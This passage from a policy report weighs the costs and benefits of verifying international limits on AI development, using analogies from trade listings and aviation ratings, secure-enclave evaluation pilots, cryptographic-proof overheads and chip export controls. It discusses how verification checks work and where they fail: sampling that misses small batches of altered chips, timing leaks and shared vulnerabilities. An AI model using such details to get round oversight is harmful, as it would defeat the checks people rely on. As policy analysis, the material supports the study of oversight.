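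*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) found a smaller drop in foreign inflows, of 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP, in a sample of 86 countries. For a country that produces $100 billion a quarter, a 2 percent drop means $2 billion less foreign money in that quarter. One test compared inflows just before and just after the publication date and found that they fell by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points of GDP. The study was designed to measure only the effect of publishing the verdict, not the effect of the weaknesses behind it, so its estimate is the better guide to what a Verifier's public finding might do by itself.

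They also found that after a country left the list, inflows recovered only 40 to 70 percent of their earlier decline, perhaps because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. If AI buyers were as slow to return, a false accusation would do lasting damage even if inspectors withdrew it within months. But Kida and Paetzold found that inflows rebounded within a few quarters of a listing, so it is unclear how long the damage lasts. Neither study shows whether listing reduced money laundering. Some payments may have moved to informal dealers or cryptocurrencies, just as customers cut off from verified AI might turn to models that anyone can download.

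A failing aviation safety rating can hurt airlines that have done nothing wrong, because the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rates national regulators rather than airlines. The FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021. According to its *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico’s Safety Assessment* (2021), Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add any. American airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican airlines' flights under their own names. A tourism-industry estimate in Aviación al Día's *Mexican airlines lost US$460 million* (2022) put the loss from the downgrade at 2.3 million passengers, though the pandemic was also disrupting travel.

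Sarmidi, Khairuddin and Zainuddin (2021), in *The Economic Impacts of Air Safety Rating Downgrade for Malaysia*, compared passenger numbers in six downgraded countries with those in 12 others from 1994 to 2018. They then simulated Malaysia's 2019 downgrade with a model of the links between industries and estimated a loss of 722.5 million ringgit, less than 0.1% of Malaysia's GDP. Only about a third of the loss fell on air transport. The FAA had faulted the Malaysian regulator, while Malaysia Airlines met the industry's international safety standards.

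Other governments often copy such verdicts. The EU banned Indonesian airlines in June 2007, two months after the FAA downgraded Indonesia. Exclusion can also last for years. Travel Tomorrow reports that the EU has only now lifted its 2006 ban on Kyrgyz airlines.

### What this suggests for AI services

If AI follows these patterns, verification would raise cross-border sales of AI services by several percent for exporters that buyers come to trust, which would be welcome but would have only a small effect on the world economy. The gain could be larger where distrust now prevents trade altogether. For example, a tax authority that refuses to send its records to any foreign model buys nothing today, and studies of existing trade provide little evidence of how much it would buy if it felt safe. Many private customers, however, already use foreign AI without asking for proof, and better checks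 would not change what they buy.

Some of the increase would come from diverted trade. Suppose a hospital buys an AI service for $100 from a firm in a country without recognised inspectors, while a certified foreign competitor charges $110. If a new rule requires certification, the hospital switches and pays $10 more. The certified exporter's sales rise by $110, which looks like a gain in trade statistics, but the uncertified firm loses a $100 sale. The hospital is better off only if certification is worth more than $10 to it.

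The uncertified firm might be perfectly safe but, like Malaysia Airlines, be supervised by an authority that foreigners do not trust. Technical checks could help poorer countries with this problem more than ISO 9000 did. An ISO certificate depends on an accrediting agency in the firm's own country, but a chip signs its reports the same way wherever it runs, so an exporter in a country with weak institutions could in principle offer the same proof as one in Germany. The exporter would still need access to chips with these features and to inspectors whom foreign buyers accept.

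The grey list also shows how a Verifier's influence could exceed its legal powers. If an AI inspectorate announced doubts about a country, cloud companies, insurers and banks might stop serving customers there to protect themselves. This could do great harm even if the inspectorate ordered no penalty, so the right to reply before it publishes its doubts might matter as much to a small state as the rules on sanctions.

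### How much now depends on AI investment

A verified limit on AI development would interrupt one of the world's largest investment booms. The economists Wachter and Wachter report that the five biggest American technology companies spent $380 billion on capital investments in 2025 and are forecast to spend about twice as much in 2026. They warn that these companies risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow to match. An IMF (2026) commentary describes an American economy in which AI-intensive industries are growing much faster than the rest.

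The Economic Policy Institute's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy* says that AI investment, together with extra spending by people whose shares have risen, is adding more than a percentage point to American GDP growth. The institute treats the imported share of this investment as an open question. Money spent on imported chips adds to other countries' output, so the larger the imported share, the less American GDP would fall if a pause stopped construction.

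The financial system could spread the damage further. The Economic Policy Institute judges that the boom in AI shares has probably become a bubble, and describes concerns that AI spending depends on fragile financing that could collapse and threaten near-term growth. If a pause cut the income lenders were counting on, losses could reach banks and pension funds that hold no direct investments in AI.

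A pause would do less financial damage if companies knew its terms in advance. If a government announced the start date, the permitted work and the conditions for resuming, borrowers would have time to renegotiate their debts. They would not have that time if an accident led to an emergency halt. Most investors would prefer no limit at all, but this gives them some reason to prefer a negotiated, verified limit to a sudden unilateral one.

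In a scenario published by a private investor in May 2026, a two-year international pause begins in 2028 and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, immediately falls by 28 percent. A year later it is still down 18 percent. These figures depend on the investor's own assumptions, including that markets would otherwise expect economic growth to reach 30 percent a year by 2040. In this model, it makes little difference whether the pause lasts one year or four. The speed of AI progress allowed afterwards matters more, because share prices depend on profits far into the future.

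A pause that lowered share prices would not reduce output by the same amount, because some of the engineers, electricity and capital it released would move to other industries, and companies could use chips built for training to serve customers instead. The lasting economic cost would be the productivity gains that better AI would have brought. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, finds that estimates of AI's productivity effect range from a few percentage points of GDP over a decade to much more if AI speeds up innovation.

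### Lost growth against a smaller chance of disaster

An invented example shows how a government might weigh that cost against greater safety. Suppose an agreement lowers annual growth by *g* for *N* years. It also lowers the probability of a disaster that would permanently destroy a share *L* of output. If the lost growth never returns, output stays lower by about *gN* for good, and the agreement breaks even when it cuts the probability of disaster by

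*Δp* = *gN*/*L*.

If output instead catches up during the *N* years after the agreement ends, the cost is much smaller. The agreement then breaks even at

*Δp* = *rgN*²/*L*,

where *r* is the rate at which the government discounts future output, after allowing for ordinary growth. The table assumes an agreement lasting three years and a discount rate of 2 percent.

| Growth lost each year (percentage points) | Share of output a disaster would destroy | Cut in risk needed if lost growth never returns (percentage points) | Cut in risk needed if output catches up (percentage points) |
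|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 7.5 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 1.5 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 20% | 45 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 100% | 9 | 0.54 |

Losing half a percentage point of growth a year roughly matches the modest forecasts for AI, and losing three points represents the optimistic ones. The larger loss makes the required cut in risk six times as large. Whether output later catches up matters even more, changing the required cut by a factor of about 17. Output might catch up if algorithms, power stations and safety research kept improving during the pause, so that developers could move faster afterwards, but it might not if investors stayed away or strict rules outlasted the agreement.

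But whether the agreement is worthwhile depends most on how much it would reduce the risk, because estimates of this differ most. In the scenario Gan uses, a joint one-year pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 27 percent, which is enough to justify the agreement in every case in the table. Completely removing a 5 percent risk, close to the median in the survey that Aarne and Petrie cite, would justify it in five of the eight cases, while removing a risk of one in a thousand would justify it in only one. Economic data can narrow the range for lost growth, but they are little help in estimating the chance of a disaster that has never happened.

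Verification also affects how much an agreement reduces the danger. If one side secretly continued the restricted work, the danger might hardly fall, while the side that complied would still lose the economic growth. Poor verification can therefore make an otherwise worthwhile agreement a bad one.

The example also treats every unit of output as equally valuable, although extra income matters less to people as they grow richer. The economist Charles Jones shows how much this can change the result in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), which considers an AI that would raise growth to 10 percent a year but carry a 1 percent chance of human extinction every year it ran. If doubling a person's income always brings the same benefit, society should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for incomes 55 times as high. If the benefit of extra income fades somewhat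 faster, society should stop after about four and a half years, when the accumulated risk is only 4 percent. People would accept more risk if AI also promised to lengthen their lives, because they would then be weighing the risk of death against longer life as well as higher income.

### Who would gain and who would pay

A limit on AI development would affect chip makers first. If imports make up a large part of American spending on data centres, much of the loss would fall outside the United States, especially on makers of processors and memory chips in Taiwan and South Korea. The size of their losses would depend on what the agreement covered. Epoch AI finds that frontier laboratories use less than half of the world's AI compute, so a rule that stopped only the largest training runs could leave much of the demand in place. But many customers buy chips now because they expect models to improve,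 and some of those orders would disappear too.

Verification would probably help the largest exporters of AI models most. Inspections and secure hardware involve fixed costs, which a big company can spread over more customers. Ferracane and colleagues make the same point about the legal contracts that European privacy rules require. Liberty Street Economics notes that a few established firms may already capture most of the profits from AI. If no other firms could afford certification, a rule meant to build trust would also protect these firms from competition.

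Catalini and colleagues expect that as AI makes most work cheap, profits will shift to companies that can certify the results and insure customers against mistakes. The same auditors and insurers could also work on inspections between states. A country with respected courts and a reputation for neutrality might then earn substantial income from AI without building a frontier model.

Countries that mostly import AI would lose less from a pause than exporters would. They would wait longer for better models but could keep adopting existing ones, which many of their firms have barely begun to use. Prices might fall as weaker developers caught up with the leaders, whose progress had paused. But importers would pay more if a certification rule left them with only two or three approved suppliers.

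The effect on poor countries is harder to judge. *The Global Impact of AI*, a 2025 IMF working paper by Cerutti and colleagues, modelled how each country's industries, skills and access to technology would shape its gains from AI. It estimated that AI could raise growth more than twice as much in advanced economies as in low-income countries. If so, slower AI would leave a smaller gap between rich and poor countries than an unrestricted boom would, but poor countries would still be worse off than if AI had spread faster.

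Poor countries would also bear their full share of any worldwide disaster while receiving a small share of the growth that made it more likely. On that comparison, they have more reason than rich countries to favour caution. The opposing argument is that an extra hundred dollars does far more for a poor family than for a rich one, and that a poor country may have no other affordable source of good diagnoses or tutoring. Which argument is stronger depends on whether AI's benefits would reach poor families, so access to existing models during a pause is especially important.

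Under a trade rule the danger for poor countries is clearer, because ISO 9000 and the grey list harmed developing countries most. These countries also have little influence over the rules. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the United Nations' advisory body on AI counted 118 countries that belonged to none of seven prominent international initiatives on AI governance. Help with certification might be worth more to them than exemptions from it, since Potoski and Prakash found that developing countries' exports were the most strongly linked to certification. Several small countries could share one inspectorate, for instance, if the large importers agreed to accept its decisions.

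## Trials and cost estimates: what the AI industry would pay and gain

An AI exporter whose sales rose by several percent because it accepted checks would be better off only if the checks cost less than the extra sales brought in. The evidence on cost consists of two trials between organisations, a few laboratory measurements and many estimates.

### The pilot with GPT-2

In 2024 OpenMined ran a pilot with staff from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic to find out whether two organisations could test a model together while each kept its material private. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues explain in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that neither side risked real secrets. The pilot used GPT-2, which anyone can download, in place of Anthropic's models, and five rows from a public biology dataset in place of the Institute's confidential tests.

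Each side kept its material on its own servers and released a mock version with the same format but invented contents. A researcher used the mock versions to write the evaluation code. Both organisations read and approved all of it, along with rules on who would receive the results. They could also check a signed report on the software in the protected machine, an H100 server that OpenMined's team had set up in Microsoft's cloud. The model and the questions were encrypted and sent there, the code ran, and the result went to the researcher who had started the job. The machine then erased everything else and shut down.

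The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the data, running the code and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the rest, about 96 percent of the time, agreeing on what to run. Trask and colleagues put the slowdown from the protected hardware at under 5 percent, but they did not measure it. The figure comes from Nvidia, which makes the chip.

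A check between hostile states would be much harder than the pilot. Nobody in the pilot tried to break into the machine or had much to gain by doing so. The researcher could see the model's whole architecture, which a developer would normally hide. Nvidia and Microsoft vouched for the machine, but China would be very unlikely to accept the word of two American companies about an American model. The pilot also covered only one evaluation of a declared model, so it could not have revealed a second model or a hidden data centre. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the pilot missed its central milestone of protecting two organisations' real secrets.

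### A trial with real secrets

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced in August 2026 that OpenMined had reached that milestone with Google DeepMind. Two evaluators tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, used questions that no model had ever processed, covering weapons, cyberattacks and other hazards. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used prompts written to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. Google could not see the prompts, and the evaluators could not see the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned.

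Developers could profit from such tests without any treaty. Models often score well because the test questions have leaked into their training data. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong signs of such leaks in about half of 31 models. A developer that had never seen the questions could show customers that leaks had not inflated its score, and the evaluator could reuse the questions.

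The trial ran on a single H100, while the largest models need many chips working together. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026 when only the GPT-2 pilot had been run, warned that the method needed large efficiency gains before it could work for frontier models. Trask and colleagues now say that legal agreements and code review hold the method back more than computing overhead does. Even if that is true on one chip, it may not be on a thousand. OpenMined's team warned after the first pilot that the timing of messages between chips could reveal proprietary details of a model, and nobody has yet shown how to prevent this in a large cluster.

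Neither trial checked how a developer had trained its model, which an agreement on AI development would probably require.

### What stronger checks cost in speed

Protected hardware is fast because both sides trust the chip maker. A cryptographic proof can show that a particular model produced a particular answer without that trust, but it takes far more computing. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured one such system, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion parameters. Proving a run on 1,024 tokens, or fragments of text, took 33.6 seconds, 341 times as long as running the model normally. For 2,048 tokens, the ratio was 249. Checking the finished proof took about 20 millionths of a second, so the Prover would do almost all the computing. Each figure comes from only one or two runs.

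At that price, companies could afford to prove only a small random sample of their answers. If a proof costs 250 times as much as the answer, proving one answer in 5,000 adds 5 percent to the computing bill. The company would have to commit to all its answers before learning which ones the Verifier had picked.

Sampling also works for training. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a system in which ordinary chips train a model while a protected processor recomputes randomly chosen steps. In a test on a standard set of small images, an unchecked step took 2.515 seconds. Checking 2 percent of the steps raised the average to 2.843 seconds, a slowdown of 13 percent, and checking 5 percent raised it to 3.284 seconds, a slowdown of 31 percent. Checks on this task took about 20 times as long as on the paper's language tasks, so these results probably overstate the slowdown for language models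 of similar size. If a developer falsified 100 steps, checking 2 percent of steps at random would have an 87 percent chance of catching at least one of them.

Sensors outside the chip can work without slowing it. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) recorded the electric current that chips drew during 62 runs lasting 23.4 hours in total. Earlier studies had used recordings of a minute or less. Some runs mixed training with permitted work or changed the timing of training steps to disguise them. All the AI runs used a model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so these recordings are weak evidence of what a sensor could detect in a frontier data centre.

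### Prices, estimates and guesses

Most other figures are untested estimates. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) estimates that a small processor that rechecked the work of one of the 192 computing units in an Nvidia Blackwell chip would need about 1/192 of the chip's power. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suppose that security hardware might add 5 percent to the cost of a chip, or 10 percent if two rival blocs each insisted on supplying their own version.

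| Layer | Cost | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip features: protected mode | Under 5% slowdown | Manufacturer's figure | Trask and colleagues |
| Chip features: rechecking one unit | About 0.5% of the chip's computing power | Estimate | *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* |
| Chip features: replacing 4 million insecure H100s | $120 billion | Estimate, at $30,000 a chip | Baker and colleagues |
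| Security hardware around each chip | 5%, or 10% if duplicated | Assumption | Aarne and Petrie |
| Rechecking 2% to 5% of training steps | 13% to 31% slowdown | Measured on a small task | *Towards TEE-Certified DP* |
| Cryptographic proof of an answer | 249 to 341 times normal running time | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model | *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* |
| Network devices and sensors | Up to one per chip, so millions; no price | Estimate | Baker and colleagues |
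| Storing user data for later checks | About 0.02% of the cost of processing it | Estimate | Baker and colleagues |
| Inspections | Possible at once; no price | Judgement | Scher and Thiergart |
| Secure neutral facilities | No price | None | None |
| Staff | 27 minutes of discussion for one small test | Measured once | Trask and colleagues |

The $120 billion cost would arise only if states judged the security features in existing chips too weak and had no other way to check the chips. Network devices and sensors could avoid this cost because owners can add them to chips already in use. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one such device in less than two years. A network tap on a link carrying 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in 10 seconds, so it would have to store only samples or analyse the traffic as it passed.

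Inspectors would probably cost little compared with the chips they inspected. The IAEA spends about €190 million a year on nuclear safeguards, which include more than 23,000 seals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would combine inspectors with cameras and devices on chips. If these measures could not give enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off. If 100,000 chips cost $30,000 each and last five years, leaving them idle wastes $600 million a year, about three times the IAEA's safeguards spending. Companies would therefore have a strong financial interest in checks that work well enough to keep their chips running.

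Interviewing an AI developer's staff would also take little time. Baker and colleagues count 1,254 people credited with work on Google's Gemini. One interviewer could speak privately with each of them for an hour in less than a working year. Interviewing everyone at a chip maker such as TSMC, which has around 100,000 employees, would be impractical.

Funders have spent very little to narrow these estimates. Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation* lists a grant of $10.9 million over two years for the kind of trial described above. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for research on the security hardware that Aarne and Petrie describe.

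### How many chips to examine

A buyer or a Verifier can't take every chip apart, so Aarne and Petrie propose examining a random sample of about 1 in 1,000. Suppose an attacker slips 1,000 altered chips into the supply. Each has a 99.9 percent chance of escaping the sample, so the chance that inspectors examine at least one is

1 − (0.999)^1000 ≈ 0.63.

Aarne and Petrie mislabel this 63 percent chance of discovery as the chance that inspectors sample none of the altered chips, though they use it correctly. The figure holds only if examiners recognise every altered chip they check. If they missed half of them, the chance of discovery would fall to 39 percent.

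The chance of detection depends heavily on how many altered chips the attacker needs. Inspectors would catch a batch of 5,000 with 99 percent probability, but a batch of 100 with only 10 percent. Sampling therefore works well against a secret training run, which needs thousands of chips. It works poorly against theft, because an attacker might need only one compromised device to copy a model out of a protected system, and inspectors would miss that device 999 times in 1,000.

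Inspectors would examine 4,000 chips from a stock of 4 million. If the examination destroyed all of them, at $30,000 each, the loss would be $120 million, or 0.1 percent of what the stock cost. The laboratory work would be an additional cost. Examining 3 chips in 1,000 would raise the chance of catching the batch of 1,000 chips to 95 percent and the loss to $360 million.

### What sales would repay the cost

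Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on chips and sells AI services worth $20 billion. If checks add 5 percent to its chip budget, they cost $500 million a year. If the developer keeps 50 cents of each extra dollar of sales after the cost of serving the customer, it needs another $1 billion in sales, or 5 percent, to break even. More generally, sales must rise by the fraction

*oB*/(*mS*),

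where *o* is the overhead, *B* the chip budget, *m* the share of each extra dollar the developer keeps, and *S* its current sales. If it kept only 25 cents of each dollar, it would need 10 percent more sales.

The best available comparison is the 7 to 9 percent rise in digital trade that Ferracane and colleagues found after the EU approved a country's privacy rules. If half of the developer's sales are abroad and verification raises them by 8 percent, it sells an extra $800 million and keeps $400 million, which does not cover the $500 million overhead. The developer would break even if the overhead were 4 percent.

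It would do better if it could choose to apply the checks only to the half of its chips that served foreign customers, because they would then cost $250 million and still bring in $400 million. An international agreement would remove that choice, since a rule on all large training runs would cover work that no customer had asked it to verify. Voluntary verification could therefore pay for itself, but compulsory verification might need another justification, such as safety.

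Companies may buy some of the technology even without a verification agreement. Anthropic's stated reasons for using protected hardware are to keep thieves from copying its models and to show users that their data stays private. If a developer has already paid for the hardware, an agreement adds only the cost of the extra checks.

### Which firms would gain and lose

The fixed costs that favour large developers could be a heavy burden for entrants. Suppose lawyers, code reviewers and auditors cost every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.1 percent of sales for the company with $20 billion in sales and 20 percent for a start-up with $100 million. The start-up could still afford to rent the equipment for a test like Google's, since Baker and colleagues put the price of an H100 at about $2 an hour.

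Exempting small developers would help. Baker and colleagues design their checks for projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, and suggest that hundreds of thousands of chips might be a practical threshold. That would exempt most start-ups, at least until customers began to demand the certificates that larger rivals had. Free standard code and contracts could lower the cost for everyone. NIST, the American standards agency, is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations, partly to inform voluntary standards.

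Makers of chips with built-in security features would have something new to sell. Nvidia, Google, Huawei and the British firm Graphcore have all built or announced some form of confidential computing. If certificates required such features, older chips would lose value, and makers of simpler chips might lose customers. But strong security could delay the release of new chips and make them run slower, and a rival government might insist on seeing the design. Network devices that work with any chip would spread the gains to other manufacturers and preserve the value of old hardware.

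Auditors would probably gain the most relative to their size. Developers usually let outsiders query a model but not see its weights or training data. Harack points out that protected machines could safely give auditors much deeper access. Auditors could then sell a more useful service.

Cloud companies could rent out the protected machines, but they would take on new duties. Baker and colleagues suggest that a cloud provider should be expected to notice and report a customer's violations, and that its silence should be treated as a sign of complicity. A provider that also develops models has a conflict of interest. In the Gemini trial, for example, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and signed the report on the machine. Competitors might prefer to have their models tested in a cloud not owned by a rival.

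Models with published weights are the easiest to test, because an evaluator can download one and run it privately. But after publication, anyone can remove the safeguards and run a copy on a few chips, where checks designed for large data centres would miss it. The developer could prove how it had trained the model and which tests the model had passed before release, but it could not guarantee how people would use it. A rule requiring developers to control their models after release would therefore amount to a ban on publishing weights.

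Customers worried only about privacy might still prefer an open model, since they can run it on their own computers and don't have to trust a supplier. A cloud company could also host the model on protected hardware and certify that it was running an unaltered copy. The host would then earn money from the certificate, and the developer would receive a share only if its licence required one.

### One set of checks for many regulators

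Harack gives no figures for how much companies could save by using one verification system for many rules. Some saving seems likely, because most rules require a Verifier to establish the same facts first. Baker and colleagues point out that limits on military models, safety tests and promises to share technology all depend on knowing which model, data and code a developer used. Once the equipment can show that, each regulator can run its own test.

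The Gemini trial is a small example. AVERI and Singapore's institute used the same method on the same model with different secret questions. But neither was enforcing a law, and both accepted Google's arrangements.

The saving depends on which costs the regulators can share. If the common system costs *F* and each of *k* regulators needs its own review costing *v*, separate systems cost *k*(*F* + *v*) and a shared one costs *F* + *kv*. With five regulators, a $10 million system and $2 million reviews, sharing cuts the total from $60 million to $20 million. If the system costs $2 million and each review costs $10 million, sharing cuts the total from $60 million to only $52 million. The pilot looks more like the second case, because people spent 27 minutes agreeing on about a minute of computing.

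Regulators could reduce the repetition by relying on each other's code reviews. With a reproducible build, anyone can turn the published source code into an identical copy of the running software, so one honest reviewer who finds a mismatch can expose a fraud to all the others. Google's trial did not achieve a reproducible build for the operating system because each build needed Google's private signing keys.

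Some rules will also conflict. To recheck past work, a Verifier may need a company to keep its users' prompts, while privacy law or the company's own contracts may require it to delete them. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping the data for only a few days or letting large customers store their own. These compromises would help, but they would require different arrangements for different customers, which would reduce the saving.

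### Trade secrets and false assurance

Companies will worry that inspectors could learn how their models work, which letting companies hide part of their code could address. Trask and colleagues describe software that checks the hidden code and confirms that it uses only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the machine. In principle, this protects both sides. In the Gemini trial, however, Google's engineers judged that rewriting the model's software to fit such a list would take too much work, and AVERI agreed to go ahead without it. Google's secrets stayed protected, but AVERI had a weaker guarantee, which a rival government with its own secrets in the machine probably could not accept.

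Customers face the opposite danger of trusting a certificate too much. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's protected-computing technologies. Manufacturers can fix many such flaws with new software, but a flaw in the circuits usually lasts as long as the chip. The usual remedy is to combine several kinds of check. If two methods each miss 30 percent of violations and fail for unrelated reasons, together they miss only 9 percent. But a state that controlled both the data centre and its suppliers might defeat both methods at once, so the combined figure could be much closer to 30 percent.

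Even perfect equipment would prove only that a model had passed a particular test. Baker and colleagues stress that somebody still has to decide whether the test measures the danger governments care about. A bank might wrongly take a certificate for passing a weapons test as evidence that the model was accurate or kept data private. Certificates should therefore name the test and the model version, and list whatever the evaluators had to take on trust, as Trask and colleagues did for the Google code that AVERI could not inspect.

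## The chip and model trade since 2025: what one-sided controls show

American export controls are the closest existing case to AI verification between states. The United States decides which foreign companies may buy the best AI chips, makes some of them accept inspections, and is now trying to learn where the chips go. It writes the rules and runs the checks without any shared agreement, and can change either on its own.

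### Selling to China under conditions

The United States has restricted sales of Nvidia's best chips to China since 2022. Nvidia responded in late 2023 with the H20, a chip weak enough to comply with the restrictions. 德正 (2025), writing for the German broadcaster DW, puts its performance at 15 to 30 percent of the H100's. The Trump administration blocked H20 sales to China in April 2025, allowed them again in July, and in August agreed to take 15 percent of the revenue.

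In December 2025 President Trump also allowed sales of the H200, which is about six times as powerful as the H20, in return for a 25 percent cut of the proceeds. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials seem to have concluded that a total ban was pushing China to build its own chips, and that selling it older American ones might slow that effort. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia has received orders from Chinese customers for H200 GPUs* (2026) reports that the licence terms capped sales to China at half of sales to American customers and required an outside laboratory to verify each shipment before it left for China. The laboratory could confirm what Nvidia was shipping, but not how the buyer later used it.

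Chinese companies were keen to buy. Kanchwala's *Nvidia Fires Up H200 AI Chip Production for China* (2026) reports a price of about $27,000 a chip and orders far above Nvidia's stock. But the approved buyers pulled back in the spring after guidance from Beijing, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026). In July the head of American export controls told Congress that exports so far were "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Small batches arrived over the summer. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) says that Beijing wanted companies to keep most of their chips outside the mainland, and CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports the resulting backlog in Hong Kong.

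| Stage | H200 chips | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Reported Chinese orders, March 2026 | More than 2 million | Kanchwala |
| American clearance for ten companies, May | Up to 750,000 | Engadget |
| Chinese approval for three companies, January | More than 400,000 | Tom's Hardware |
| Total Chinese approvals, as reported in July | Possibly fewer than 200,000 | CNA |
| Deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent by August | About 20,000 | Deccan Chronicle |
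| Stock waiting in Hong Kong, November | About 600,000 | CNA |

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October, about 2 percent of its $115.8 billion revenue (Mathur, *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*, 2026). It then stopped these shipments without explaining why. China once accounted for at least a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue (RTTNews, *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders*, 2026).

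These figures are hard to reconcile. At $27,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would buy about 90,000 chips, while the Hong Kong stockpile would be worth about $16 billion. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet sold most of the stockpile, or had recorded the sales elsewhere. The stockpile figure comes from two unnamed people, so Nvidia's accounts are the stronger evidence.

### Why Beijing held back

On 31 July 2025, the same month that Washington allowed H20 sales again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in the chip. Its statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips and American experts' claims that tracking and remote shutdown were already mature technologies. The bill behind the lawmakers' calls was about two months old and had not become law,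 but Beijing cited it as a reason to distrust chips already on sale.

Nvidia denied the charge, and its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argued that such functions should not exist at all. The denial could hardly settle the question, because outsiders can't fully inspect a working AI chip. Within two weeks, Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from using the H20, most strongly for government and security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban* reports that about 700,000 H20s were left idle. Engadget reports that Beijing also worried about hidden vulnerabilities in the H200, because the chips had to pass through American territory for Washington to collect its share.

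Distrust is one explanation for the weak trade. The others are price and Beijing's policy of building up its own chip makers.

Price explains little. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier. That is more than $110,000 a chip, including the rest of the server. Buyers who pay four times the list price are not deterred by Washington's 25 percent charge. They also don't seem to fear Nvidia's hardware much, since CNA also reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of its less powerful graphics cards, with a total list price of over $35 billion.

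Industrial policy explains more of China's restrictions on the H200 than fear of a hidden off-switch does. When Washington first offered the chip, Chinese officials considered making companies buy a set share of domestic chips with each purchase, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). They later wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for running models and to save the H200 for training, where domestic chips are weaker. The instruction to keep H200s outside the mainland also fits this motive, because it protects the home market for Chinese chip makers. It would not protect Chinese companies from an off-switch, which would work just as well in their data centres abroad.

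Kanchwala reports that China was to bar the H200 from government agencies, the armed forces, critical infrastructure and state-owned companies. Fear of hidden functions probably best explains this rule, because sabotage or spying would do the most harm in those places. Industrial policy probably accounts for most of the missing sales overall.

The two motives overlap. Within about four months, Washington blocked sales of the H20, reopened them and demanded a share of the revenue. A government that watched this would want its own chip supply even if it were certain the H20 contained no backdoor.

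Beijing can develop domestic chips as an alternative. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying the Stack* (2026) puts Huawei's 2025 research budget at $27.5 billion and says that the company, China's leading maker of AI chips, plans a cluster of 500,000 AI processors for late 2026. In *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, James (2026) judges that the H200 came too late because domestic chips were already taking over the market. The black-market prices, however, suggest that domestic chips had not yet met the demand.

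### China's own draft controls

In October 2026 China proposed controls of its own on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would cover deploying restricted models abroad, but foreigners could still use them through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Already public technology would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simpler licences. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until a final list takes effect.

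The draft would give Beijing some of the power over foreign users that it objects to the United States having. A customer who uses a Chinese model through a website depends on a company in China to keep it running, whereas one who has downloaded the model does not. The draft restricts deployment abroad more than remote use, so it favours the arrangement that leaves control in China. Simpler licences for open-source models soften this effect. Those models are the main reason foreign developers choose Chinese AI over American services they can't inspect.

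### Renting instead of buying

Chinese companies that could not import the best chips could still rent time on them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there began to serve Chinese customers. On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, moved to restrict this business.

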